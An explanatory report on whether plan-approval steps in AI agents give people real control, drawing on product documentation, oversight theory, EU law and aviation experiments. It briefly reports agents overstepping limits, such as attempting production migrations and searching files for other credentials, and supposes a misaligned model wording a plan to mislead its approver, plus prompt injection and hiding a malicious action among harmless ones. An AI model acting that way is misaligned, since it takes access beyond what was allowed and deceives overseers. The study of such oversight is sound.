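# Do plan approval steps keep humans in control of AI agents?

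## How plan approval works in AI agents

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over several steps. It can edit files, run commands, fill in web forms and send messages itself, whereas a chatbot answers with text, which usually causes harm only if a person acts on it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents. To qualify, a system had to work with little supervision, pursue a high-level goal by breaking it into parts, change things outside the conversation, and adapt to new or loosely worded tasks. In practice, it had to make at least three tool calls reliably without step-by-step instructions.

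Staufer and colleagues also use a scale of autonomy defined by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, or observer. The approver is near the hands-off end. The agent does the work, and the person decides whether it may go ahead.

Many products include a plan approval step, in which the agent shows what it intends to do and waits for a person to accept, edit or reject the plan. The approver is usually the same person who wants the task done. One argument for this step comes from the AI company Anthropic, which wrote in *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) that agents are valuable because they can work independently, but that people should keep control over how agents pursue their goals, especially before high-stakes decisions.

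### One task from request to result

Suppose a shop keeps the records of 6,000 customers in a database on an old server. The owner asks a coding agent to move the database to a new hosting service and shut down the old server.

The agent begins by looking around. It reads the website's code, lists the tables in the old database and checks how the site connects to it. Then it writes a plan:

1. Export the customer records.
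2. Create matching tables on the new service.
3. Copy the records across, merging duplicates that share an email address.
4. Compare the totals.
5. Point the website at the new database.
6. Delete the old one.

The owner now has a short plan to read, and the agent has not yet changed anything. The owner can accept the plan, reword a step or reject the whole thing. They can also ask what counts as a duplicate, how long the site will be offline or whether there is a backup.

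A careful reader could find two flaws in the plan. Couples who share an email address would become one customer, and step 6 removes the only fallback before anyone has used the new system for a day. The plan also doesn't account for the shop's billing program, which reads from the old database and which the agent never opened. The owner may know this, but nothing in the plan would remind them.

After approval, the agent starts running commands. Depending on the settings, it may pause before some of them and show the owner exactly what it is about to run. The owner can watch the work and interrupt it, but much of the appeal of using an agent is being free to do something else. If the export fails because of a missing password, the agent has to find a workaround, and the approved plan doesn't specify which workarounds are acceptable.

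At the end, the agent reports which tables it copied, which totals it compared and which files it changed. The owner can open the site and look up a few customers. Changes to the website's code are easy to undo, but the old database is gone.

### Three points at which a person can check

The owner had three different chances to catch a mistake, and each put different material in front of them.

| Kind of check | When it comes | What the person sees | In the database move |
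|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | Before the work starts | The intended steps, mostly in ordinary language | All six steps, including the merging of duplicates |
| Action approval | During the work, just before one action | One exact command, payment or message | The command that deletes the old database |
| Review of finished work | After the work, or after a stage of it | Changed files, a log, a summary | The new database and the edits to the website's code |

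Of these, only a plan shows the whole task before any of it happens. But a plan is vague because the agent has not yet written the commands, and a sound plan can still lead to a wrong command. An action prompt shows the exact command, but only one out of dozens, often with little sign of why it matters. For example, a prompt to delete a database looks the same whether or not the database was first copied successfully.

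Whether finished work can still be stopped depends on the task. Google's coding agent Jules works inside a virtual machine, separate from the company's own code. According to Google's *Reviewing code changes*, the user gets a running log, a line-by-line comparison of old and new code, and a final summary, then chooses whether to publish the result. The reviewer can therefore still keep a bad change out. If an agent has already deleted a database or sent an email, a reviewer can only find out what happened.

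People also seem to treat plan approval differently from approval of single actions. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to allow a single action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Findings about one kind of approval are therefore weak evidence about the other.

The level of detail is a problem for all three. Anthropic acknowledges that people can't judge whether an agent is on track if they get too little information, and that too much overwhelms them with irrelevant detail. It describes its solution, a live to-do list, as a middle ground that needs more work.

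### Plan mode in Claude Code

Claude Code has several permission modes, according to Anthropic's current documentation. In Manual mode, the agent stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. "Accept edits" mode lets it edit, move and delete files in the project folder without asking. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place. Two other modes suit unattended work. One refuses any action that would otherwise need the user's approval, and the other, "bypass permissions", turns off nearly all checks.

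In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan. Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves the plan, unless the user opened a terminal session with the bypass option available. In that case, the agent still has instructions to plan without editing, but any edit it attempts will go through.

When the plan is ready, the user normally gets three choices:

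- "Yes, and use auto mode"
- "Yes, manually approve edits"
- "No, keep planning", with room to tell the agent what to change

The user can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it before the agent proceeds. Shift+Tab switches modes elsewhere in the program but approves the plan at this prompt, so a recorded approval doesn't prove that anyone read the plan.

Each "yes" both accepts the plan and decides who will check the actions that follow. If the shop owner chooses manual approval, they will see each edit before it happens. If they choose auto mode, an automated reviewer checks the actions instead. It blocks production migrations (changes to a live database) by default, so it would probably halt the move at some point until the owner explicitly named that step. But the blocking rules that Anthropic lists concern dangerous kinds of action and the limits of the user's request, and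 none requires checking an action against the approved plan.

The owner can add conditions in conversation, such as requiring the agent to wait for a review before it deploys anything. The automated reviewer will then block deployment until the owner lifts the condition. Because the reviewer rereads the conversation at each check, it can lose the condition when Claude Code condenses a long session to save space. Anthropic advises users who need a firm guarantee to write a rule into the settings.

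Default approval settings have changed a good deal in 2026. When *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a trial feature, the agent asked by default before every file write and shell command. On August 14, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and Team subscriptions. In an October 22 update, it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps, starting the following week. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode on every type of plan, except for organisations that use Anthropic's health-privacy configuration. A user's saved choice of mode still overrides the default.

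A person who installs Claude Code today usually won't be asked to approve a plan or each command. To get a plan, they have to switch to plan mode or start their request with "/plan", though a team can make plan mode the default for a project. When Anthropic changed the default, it still recommended that users review the agent's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to production systems, such as the database move.

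### Browsing and research agents

Anthropic's browsing agent, Claude in Chrome, has changed in the same way. It works from a panel beside the web page, and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* covers two versions of that panel. In the classic version, if the user chooses manual approval, the agent first presents a plan that names the websites it will visit and the approach it will take. The user can click "Approve plan" or "Make changes". After approval, the agent works on its own within those limits, but still asks before it downloads a file or enters sensitive information. Anthropic promises that the agent "will not deviate from the stated plan without requesting your permission first". Software can easily enforce a list of permitted websites, but an "approach" is much harder to enforce, and the guide doesn't explain how Anthropic does it.

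The newer panel has no plan step. It approves actions automatically by default, and a user who switches to manual approval answers a prompt for each action or each website. In an earlier version of the guide, Anthropic wrote that manual approval always began with a plan. Only Enterprise customers whose administrators have not yet enabled the newer panel still have the classic one.

Research agents still include a plan approval step. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the user describes a question and the agent proposes a research plan, which the user can edit before the work begins. The user can then follow progress, interrupt to change the focus or the permitted sources, and check the finished report against its citations. Google's Gemini has a similar step, with buttons labelled "Edit plan" and "Start research", according to *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*. The stakes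 are lower than in the shop's case because OpenAI lets the agent read from connected apps during research but not write to them. A bad plan can waste time or produce a misleading report, but it doesn't change the user's data.

The companies mostly recommend plans as a way to get better work. In the training lesson *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, Anthropic argues that waiting to review the finished code is too late, because rework is slow by then. In *Plan Mode*, xAI recommends planning for unclear requirements and high-impact restructuring, and suggests skipping it for obvious fixes. AI Engineer's write-up of a conference session on Gemini's research agent adds that the extra step signals to users that their request is different from an ordinary chat. These reasons are sensible, but a planning step can improve the average result and still do little to stop a rare, disastrous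 action.

### Consent, exception and inattention

Two terms for these arrangements come from research on automation, much of it older than language models. Under management by consent, the machine may act only after a person agrees, while under management by exception, it acts unless a person intervenes.

A product can shift from management by consent to management by exception without much notice. Jules shows its plan, including steps and assumptions, with an approval button, which looks like management by consent. But Google says in *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* that if the user navigates away, a timer will eventually approve the plan, "so there is no need to babysit". The shop owner who leaves for lunch may come back to find the work under way. Since January 2026, a second agent has reviewed plans that need no human decision, according to Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic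 for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026). Even when the user must click to approve a plan, the work that follows is often managed by exception, because the agent carries on unless the user interrupts.

Three further terms describe how attention fails. Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely because it has usually worked. For example, after ten good plans, the owner skims the eleventh. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation instead of seeking or weighing other information. The owner might accept the agent's assurance that no other program uses the old database, when a call to the bookkeeper would have revealed that the billing program does. Approval fatigue means scrutinizing requests less as the number of requests grows. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives it as a main reason Anthropic built that feature. Because these failures have different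 causes, they may need different remedies. Fewer prompts should reduce fatigue, but they wouldn't reduce complacency that comes from a long run of good results.

### Two questions for the evidence

Plan approval keeps a person in control only if that person notices bad plans and their approval limits the agent to what they agreed to.

Whether plan approval can catch a dangerous action depends partly on why the agent takes it. Anthropic lists four causes of dangerous actions. One is an honest mistake, such as mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. If the shop's agent made that mistake while planning, it might well appear in the plan, and an owner who knew the servers could catch it. Another cause is overeagerness. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that attempted migrations against a production database, and one that met a login error partway through a task and began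 searching files for other credentials. If an agent improvises like this after its plan is approved, the approver has had no chance to review those steps.

Prompt injection, in which text planted in a file or web page redirects the agent, can also happen after approval, for example while the agent is copying a customer's notes. The remaining cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Such a model could word its plan to mislead the approver about what the agent will do, in which case both safeguards fail.

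Researchers need different studies to test whether people catch flaws in a plan and whether the agent follows the plan they approve. An experiment in which people look for flaws in written plans can measure how many they find, but not whether an agent would have followed the corrected version. Researchers can measure plan adherence, meaning how closely an agent's actions follow the plan it showed, without a human approver. But perfect adherence would not help the shop owner who approved the merging of duplicates, because the mistake was in the plan itself.

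## What meaningful control requires and how to measure it

A single good or bad outcome is weak evidence of whether approval gives people control. An owner can study the plan for the database move and still miss a fault, or approve a sound plan at a glance and suffer no harm. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have tried to set out what a person needs to oversee a machine, and their conditions suggest quantities that an experiment can measure.

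### What the approver needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can do this reliably only with all four of the following:

- causal power: some action open to the person would really avert the harm
- epistemic access: the person knows enough to recognise the risk and pick that action
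- self-control: the person can choose the action and follow through, which includes staying attentive
- fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests suitable weight

The shop owner seems to have causal power, since they can reject the plan or rewrite step 6. But if the agent deleted the old database anyway, the edit would be what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", like a stop button that doesn't work. An option still counts as real if it is expensive, such as halting a whole production line.

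Epistemic access doesn't require complete knowledge. The owner may know nothing about database commands and still see that deleting the only fallback is a bad idea. But the plan gives them no way to see the problem with the billing program. Self-control can fail through no fault of the person. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which could be so dull that a normal person's mind would wander.

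The condition on intentions can be hard to meet, even though the shop owner doesn't want to lose customer records. Sterz and colleagues describe a role conflict that probably affects many users of AI agents. In their example, an HR manager has to invite the best candidates and also guard against unfair recommendations from the hiring software, and these duties can conflict. Similarly, the shop owner wants the move finished but is also responsible for keeping it from going wrong, and every objection delays it.

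Approvers' working conditions also affect how well they review plans. People who see a machine's answer before forming their own tend to notice whatever fits it, and approvers always see the agent's plan first. Making approvers accountable for their decisions can make them more attentive, but someone who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output through to avoid the paperwork.

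Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. So an approver who couldn't have seen a flaw generally isn't responsible for missing it, even if the log records their approval. Participants in a drone experiment seem to have felt something similar, since *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a crash, than those who had one.

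### Control through the design of the system

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts with weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Many governments and campaigners had agreed that such weapons must stay under "meaningful human control", but nobody had a detailed theory of what the phrase meant. The paper argues that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on is in the loop but has too little information and too few options to control much.

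They propose two necessary conditions. One, which they call tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, so that its behaviour would change if those changed. They illustrate a failure of tracking with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly by detecting snow in the background. It would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf.

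Tracking requires more than following the plan. Suppose the owner wants duplicates merged so that each customer has one record. An agent that tracked this reason would stop when it found two different names under one email address, even though the approved plan was to merge them.

The other condition, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person need not be present at the critical moment. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when a crash happens, but is responsible for it because they chose to drink. Similarly, a pilot has a duty to check in advance that the cockpit systems will let them act as they should. The pilot relies on engineers and inspectors for much of this, so the designers have a duty to make such checks feasible.

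On this account, a click just before an action is not enough for control, and it is not always necessary. Some writers on weapons insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree. They argue that people can exercise control at a distance if the machine tracks the right reasons, although they doubt that existing military procedures will guarantee this for future weapons. An owner could therefore exercise control by approving a plan an hour before the work or by choosing a suitable limit in the settings.

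The account is hard to apply as a test because people have to agree on whose reasons count. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, adds that reasons don't always favour a single option. Deleting the old database saves hosting fees and keeping it preserves a fallback, so a sensible owner might choose either. A plan approval step can then be useful even if the plan contains no error, because it lets the owner choose.

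### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. The classification depends largely on how a system is used, so an agent that screens job applicants could well qualify, while one that moves a shop's database probably wouldn't.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

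- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act allows exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

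None of this applies yet, because an amending law postponed the high-risk rules. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates that law to 27 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

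Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in Article 14. Understanding and interpreting the system correspond to epistemic access, and the powers to override and stop it correspond to causal power and self-control. Little in Article 14 corresponds directly to fitting intentions.

The bigger gap for measurement is that Article 14 requires providers to *enable* oversight but sets no detection rate that overseers must reach. The EU's own data protection supervisor is stricter and counts oversight as effective only if human involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes (EDPS, 2025). Regulators could use a checklist to confirm that a stop button exists, but they would need an experiment to learn whether people press it at the right time. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum) describes this as a choice between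 simple checklists that may not work and tests that take a lot of resources.

### Green's objection

Rules like Article 14 assume that people with the right information and powers will use them well. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world and concluded that this assumption has little support.

Green's evidence comes mostly from algorithms that make predictions. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges did overrule defendants' risk scores, but often to detain people the tool had recommended releasing. Explaining the algorithm's reasoning sometimes made people trust it more even when it was wrong, and training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it. Green also points out that agencies adopt an algorithm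 because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

The objection also concerns blame. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the technology blamed its users, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation. Green agrees that the investigators could have been more thorough, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they put an unreliable system into use. A rule that requires human oversight can make it easier to misplace blame, because it reassures the public about a flawed system and provides someone junior to blame when the system fails.

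Green proposes that agencies should have to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval before using it. Green does not conclude that algorithms should run unsupervised.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed and that dismissing oversight altogether would be premature. In some studies, operators did identify a machine's errors. Green cites one in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's mistakes. Green accepts that how far better design could improve oversight is an open question. One promising idea is "cognitive forcing", for example making people reach a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's answer. However, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports an experiment in which cognitive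 forcing did not make physicians any better at overseeing a diagnostic system.

Another reply is that one person should not have to do all the oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose several layers. Someone checks individual outputs as they appear, developers look for patterns across many cases, and compliance officers enforce rules and contracts. This would help with blame as well as detection, but a shop owner working alone has no such colleagues. Only the company that makes the agent can notice that its plans often omit a backup.

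The tracing condition also rules out the scapegoating that Green describes. Kozlovski discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 and argues that simply naming the safety driver as responsible would not satisfy the condition. The responsible person must have suitable training, and the system must make it technically possible for them to act.

It is unclear how far Green's evidence applies to plan approval. A judge has no obvious way to know that a risk score is wrong, whereas the shop owner knows some things about the business that the agent doesn't, such as which customers are married to each other, which should make some flaws easier to catch. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents are harder to oversee than older systems were. The user has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is safe,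 and an agent produces material faster than anyone can review it. Mitchell and colleagues add that continued reliance on automation gradually weakens the skills people need for oversight. They still want people to oversee agents, but with much more help from developers and employers.

### Three chances multiplied together

Only measurement can settle how much of Green's objection applies to plan approval. Gaube and colleagues offer a starting point when they write that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is of identifying them, and how well the available interventions work. For plan approval, these become three probabilities:

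share of flaws corrected = chance that the flaw is visible in the plan × chance that the approver detects a visible flaw × chance that the correction takes effect

With illustrative values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9, the result is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.216. Out of 1,000 flawed tasks, 600 have a flaw that a reader could find in the plan. The approver notices 240 of those, and the agent carries out 216 of the corrections, which leaves 784 flaws uncorrected.

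Approval corrects only about a fifth of the flaws, even though none of the three values looks disastrous by itself. An approver who noticed every visible flaw would still correct only 54%, mainly because 40% of flaws never appear in the plan. If every flaw were visible and the approver noticed the same share of them as before, approval would correct 36%. If instead the agent obeyed every correction, approval would correct only 24%. The priorities would change with other starting values, so a company needs to estimate all three before it decides what to improve.

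The conditions from Sterz and colleagues correspond to factors in this product. Visibility and detection both concern epistemic access. Detection also depends on self-control and fitting intentions, and causal power determines whether a correction takes effect.

Each probability applies only to the flaws that remain at that stage. If an experimenter plants visible flaws in written plans and people notice 40% of them, the experiment has measured only detection. Reporting 40% as the share of all flaws that approval prevents would nearly double the true figure in this example.

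Averages can also mislead. Suppose half of all flaws are mistaken steps that always appear in the plan, and approvers catch 60% of them. The other half are actions the agent improvises later, which never appear in the plan. If 90% of corrections take effect, approval corrects 54% of the mistaken steps and none of the improvised actions, or 27% of all flaws. That average hides the difference between the two kinds of flaw, and it gives a lost database the same weight as a misspelt label.

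### Why a rejection rate proves little

Companies that run agents can count rejections far more easily than they can estimate those probabilities. Green describes official guidance in Europe that relies on a similar count. Under this guidance, a decision should be treated as fully automated if the human reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often, because a person who never objects is probably rubber-stamping.

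A rejection rate includes both correct and mistaken rejections. For example, two approvers might receive the same 1,000 plans, of which 100 are flawed. One detects 40% of the flawed plans and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones. The other rejects 39% of all the plans at random without reading them, a rate chosen to match the share of plans that Claude Code users reject.

| | Careful but fallible approver | Random approver |
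|---|---|---|
| Flawed plans rejected | 40 of 100 | 39 of 100 |
| Sound plans rejected | 45 of 900 | 351 of 900 |
| Overall rejection rate | 8.5% | 39% |
| Plans approved | 915 | 610 |
| Flawed plans among those approved | 60 (6.6%) | 61 (10%) |

The random approver rejects more than four times as many plans as the other approver, but the share of flawed plans among those it approves is the same as in the original batch. The two approvers stop almost the same number of flawed plans. The main difference is that the random one also rejects 351 sound plans.

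A low rejection rate is just as ambiguous. If only 3% of plans were flawed, a perfect approver would reject 3%. Users also reject plans for reasons other than errors, such as changing their minds about what they want.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, can separate these cases. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models act as the overseers, defines the theory's two main quantities. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the overseer tells flawed work from sound work. The criterion is how much evidence of a problem the overseer needs before rejecting the work.

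In the standard version of the theory, d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false rejection rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The careful approver has a d′ of about 1.4, and the random one has a d′ of zero. If the careful approver became more suspicious without judging plans any better, they might detect 70% of flawed plans but reject about 19% of sound ones. The share of flawed plans among those approved would fall to about 4%, but unnecessary rejections would rise from 45 to roughly 174. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage a flawed plan does.

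To calculate either quantity, researchers must know which plans were flawed. They can plant flaws themselves or have experts check a sample of plans, but they can't identify flawed plans from a record of clicks.

### When asking more often lowers safety

So far the detection rate has been fixed, which assumes that a reviewer gives the five-hundredth request as much attention as the fifth. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, June 2026) drops that assumption. It concerns action approval and studies how often an automatic guard should pass a coding agent's actions to a person.

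Turan assumes that a reviewer is perfectly reliable up to some number of requests, called the capacity *C*, and then gets worse. After ℓ requests, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr)$$

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 misses nothing in the first 25 requests. Reliability then drops by two percentage points per request, reaching 60% at the 45th and a minimum of 20% at the 65th.

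For the simulation, Turan collected 125 possible actions, many of them deliberately difficult, such as a deletion command hidden in encoded text. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. A guard made of fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score. Actions below a chosen threshold ran automatically, and the rest went to the simulated reviewer. A dangerous action could get through because the guard scored it below the threshold or because the tired reviewer approved it. Turan varied the threshold to find the safest setting.

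| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard asks about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, asking about every action was less safe than asking about roughly two-thirds of them. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. When the guard asked about 88% of routine actions, the attack had a 40% chance of success with 50 harmless actions. When it asked about only 26%, the attack always failed until there were around 100 harmless actions. With 250, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time under either policy.

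The simulation involved no real reviewers, and Turan acknowledges that the main result follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve. The result also depends heavily on the reviewer's assumed capacity. By the same formula, a reviewer who could handle all 125 requests without tiring would catch everything, so asking every time would be safest. The formula also assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake and that a tired one never recovers with rest. The labels are debatable too, because Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and they agreed only moderately about which actions were dangerous (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The simulation shows that asking more often *can* reduce safety, but it can't identify the point at which this happens for real people.

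A simpler calculation with invented numbers shows why the effect is possible. Suppose an agent attempts ten dangerous actions in a week. One guard sends the user 20 requests, which include eight of the ten, and the user catches half of those, or four. Another guard sends 500 requests, which include all ten, but the user now catches only 10% of them, or one. To catch four, the user would need a detection rate of 40% across the 500 requests.

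The result depends on the guard as well as the user, because asking less often is safer only if the guard is good at choosing what to ask about. If the 20 requests had included only two of the dangerous actions, the user would have caught one on average, and the shorter list would have been no safer.

Plan approval can replace dozens of requests with one, but someone who reads long plans all day could run out of attention after far fewer than 25. Turan's formula counts requests regardless of length, so it treats a two-word command and a six-step plan as equally tiring.

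## Experiments with pilots and other operators of automation

Turan uses a formula to represent a tired reviewer, but aviation psychologists have spent decades watching real people supervise flawed machines. Some of their experiments tested the same arrangement as plan approval, in which a machine proposes an action and a person has to agree.

### The case for consent in the cockpit

By 1991, an airliner's flight computer could fly most of a route from instructions that the crew typed in before take-off. Charles Billings, a researcher at NASA, worried about how little this left the pilots to do. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991), he argued for management by consent, in which the automation would pursue goals that the crew had set but would need their agreement before each new phase of flight or critical procedure. The only example in service that he knew of was the Airbus A320,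 which would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until a pilot enabled it.

Billings expected that requiring pilots' consent would keep them aware of what the automation was about to do and give them a chance to stop it. It could also limit the influence of "smart" decision-making systems, which Billings thought would reach the cockpit only slowly. But the consent had to be informed, and researchers still had to work out how to ask for it "without the consent becoming perfunctory". Requests meant only to prove that the pilot was paying attention would fail, because pilots would resent them and find ways around them.

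Billings suggested showing pilots how a clearance (an instruction from air traffic control) would change their flight plan, and with what consequences, before they accepted it. He also suggested that pilots should have to agree actively to any change, and ideally be able to negotiate one part of a clearance, such as an altitude, without rejecting the rest. The "Edit plan" button in Gemini's research agent offers something similar.

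Accidents had already shown how a backup can weaken the safeguard it supports. As a backup to the crew's own checks, airliners had an alarm that was supposed to sound if the crew tried to take off with the aircraft wrongly configured. Before crashes at Detroit and Dallas, the crews apparently failed to make those checks, and the alarms failed too. Billings suspected that years of reliable alarms had affected how pilots behaved.

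*Automation management strategies: pilot preferences and operational experiences* surveyed 206 airline pilots and found that they strongly preferred management by consent to management by exception or full automation, mainly because it left them in control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, the workload was high or the task was less critical. Automation had surprised 78.2% of the pilots at some point.

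*Teammates Instead of Tools* also found advantages in an experiment with drones. It compared four ways of identifying targets: doing it manually, receiving advice, consenting to the drone's choice, and being able to veto it. Participants performed better and had less stress and workload with consent or veto than with the other two. Stress was slightly higher with a veto than with consent, and one participant said they would rather confirm a choice before the drone acted on it. However, good average performance doesn't show that people would have caught the drone's mistakes.

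### Thirty pilots and eight flawed descents

*Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested whether consent is informed. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents in a simulator while responding to clearances from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict that should have led them to refuse or intervene.

An earlier paper on this research, Olson and Sarter's *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999), divides the conflicts into two main types. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong. It might break another restriction on the flight or be impossible to follow, such as an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is fine, but the automation does less than the pilot expects, does more, or carries out the task in an unexpected way.

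The pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did particularly badly with implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected.

For example, Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains that when a 757 pilot selects a different runway, the flight computer deletes the altitude restrictions already entered for the descent. The designers assumed that the aircraft would often be landing from the opposite direction, which would make the old restrictions useless. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the pilot to obey the old restrictions. Pilots often don't notice the deletion.

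Pilots of highly automated aircraft check their instruments for the changes they expect rather than scanning them all equally. If the automation does too little, an expected change is missing, and a pilot looking for it has a good chance of noticing. If it does everything they expected plus something else, every check succeeds. To catch the extra action, the pilot would have to look for something they had no reason to think of, or the display would have to draw attention to it. Olson and Sarter found that pilots had trouble predicting what the system would do and that it gave them poor feedback.

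The shop owner could make the same mistake. If they asked the agent to move the database, they would look for steps that copy the records and reconnect the website. After finding those, they might skim past the extra step that merges duplicates. The plan does mention the merging in plain words, which is better feedback than the pilots had.

According to Olson, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened a page containing the information they needed to detect one error still missed the error. Olson blames a cluttered layout full of similar-looking numbers. The experiment also compared text and graphic displays of clearances, but Olson does not name either format as a solution in the main conclusions.

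Some pilots used a system that loaded clearances from air traffic control directly into the flight computer and autopilot panel. They knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice the impossible descent. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they were slow to respond or tried to fix an autopilot they wrongly thought was broken. Entering the numbers by hand probably made pilots think about them.

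Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours in that type of aircraft were less likely to detect inappropriate behaviour by the automation than pilots with fewer or more hours. Olson suggests that they had forgotten parts of their initial training without yet gaining enough experience to make up for it. In a dissertation on the research, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), Olson found that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation both made detection worse.

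These results are the best evidence from aviation that a person can have the power to refuse and still fail to use it. But they come from only 30 pilots, who faced a conflict in every descent, far more often than an airline crew normally would. People tend to miss rare problems more often than common ones, so pilots could miss an even larger share of conflicts on ordinary flights.

In a study that comes closer to approving a whole plan, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave pilots a computer that suggested routes around bad weather. According to Olson, the pilots often followed risky suggestions when the computer had failed to consider where a storm was heading. Although the pilots were free to choose another route, Olson treats this as a loss of authority because the decision process was too complicated for them to assess properly.

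### Complacency and automation bias

After the shop owner approves the plan, their job changes from making a decision to watching for trouble, which is the subject of most experiments on automation complacency.

In the best-known of these experiments, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people fly a simple computer simulation for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

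A large gap appeared after about 20 minutes. People whose automation had constant reliability caught about 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 82% for people whose automation varied in reliability. In a second experiment, people who only had to monitor the system detected malfunctions very efficiently under both conditions. Complacency therefore seems to depend on competition for attention as well as on trust. An owner watching the database move is in a situation closer to the second experiment, unless they are also serving customers, which makes it closer to the first.

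Automation that varied in reliability kept people alert, but designers are unlikely to make a product worse for that reason. They could instead plant occasional fake faults, as airport security does with images of weapons in X-ray scans, though this adds work and can annoy people.

Experiments on automation bias test how people respond to a machine's advice. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students performed a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid and some without. The instruments were always correct, and the students knew this. The aid was very reliable but occasionally failed to report an event or recommended the wrong action.

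When the automated aid did not flag an event, people using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people without an aid. Missing such an event is called an omission error. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, people followed it about 65% of the time. Following such a recommendation is called a commission error. Approving a plan with a bad step is a commission error, and failing to notice that a plan lacks a backup is closer to an omission error.

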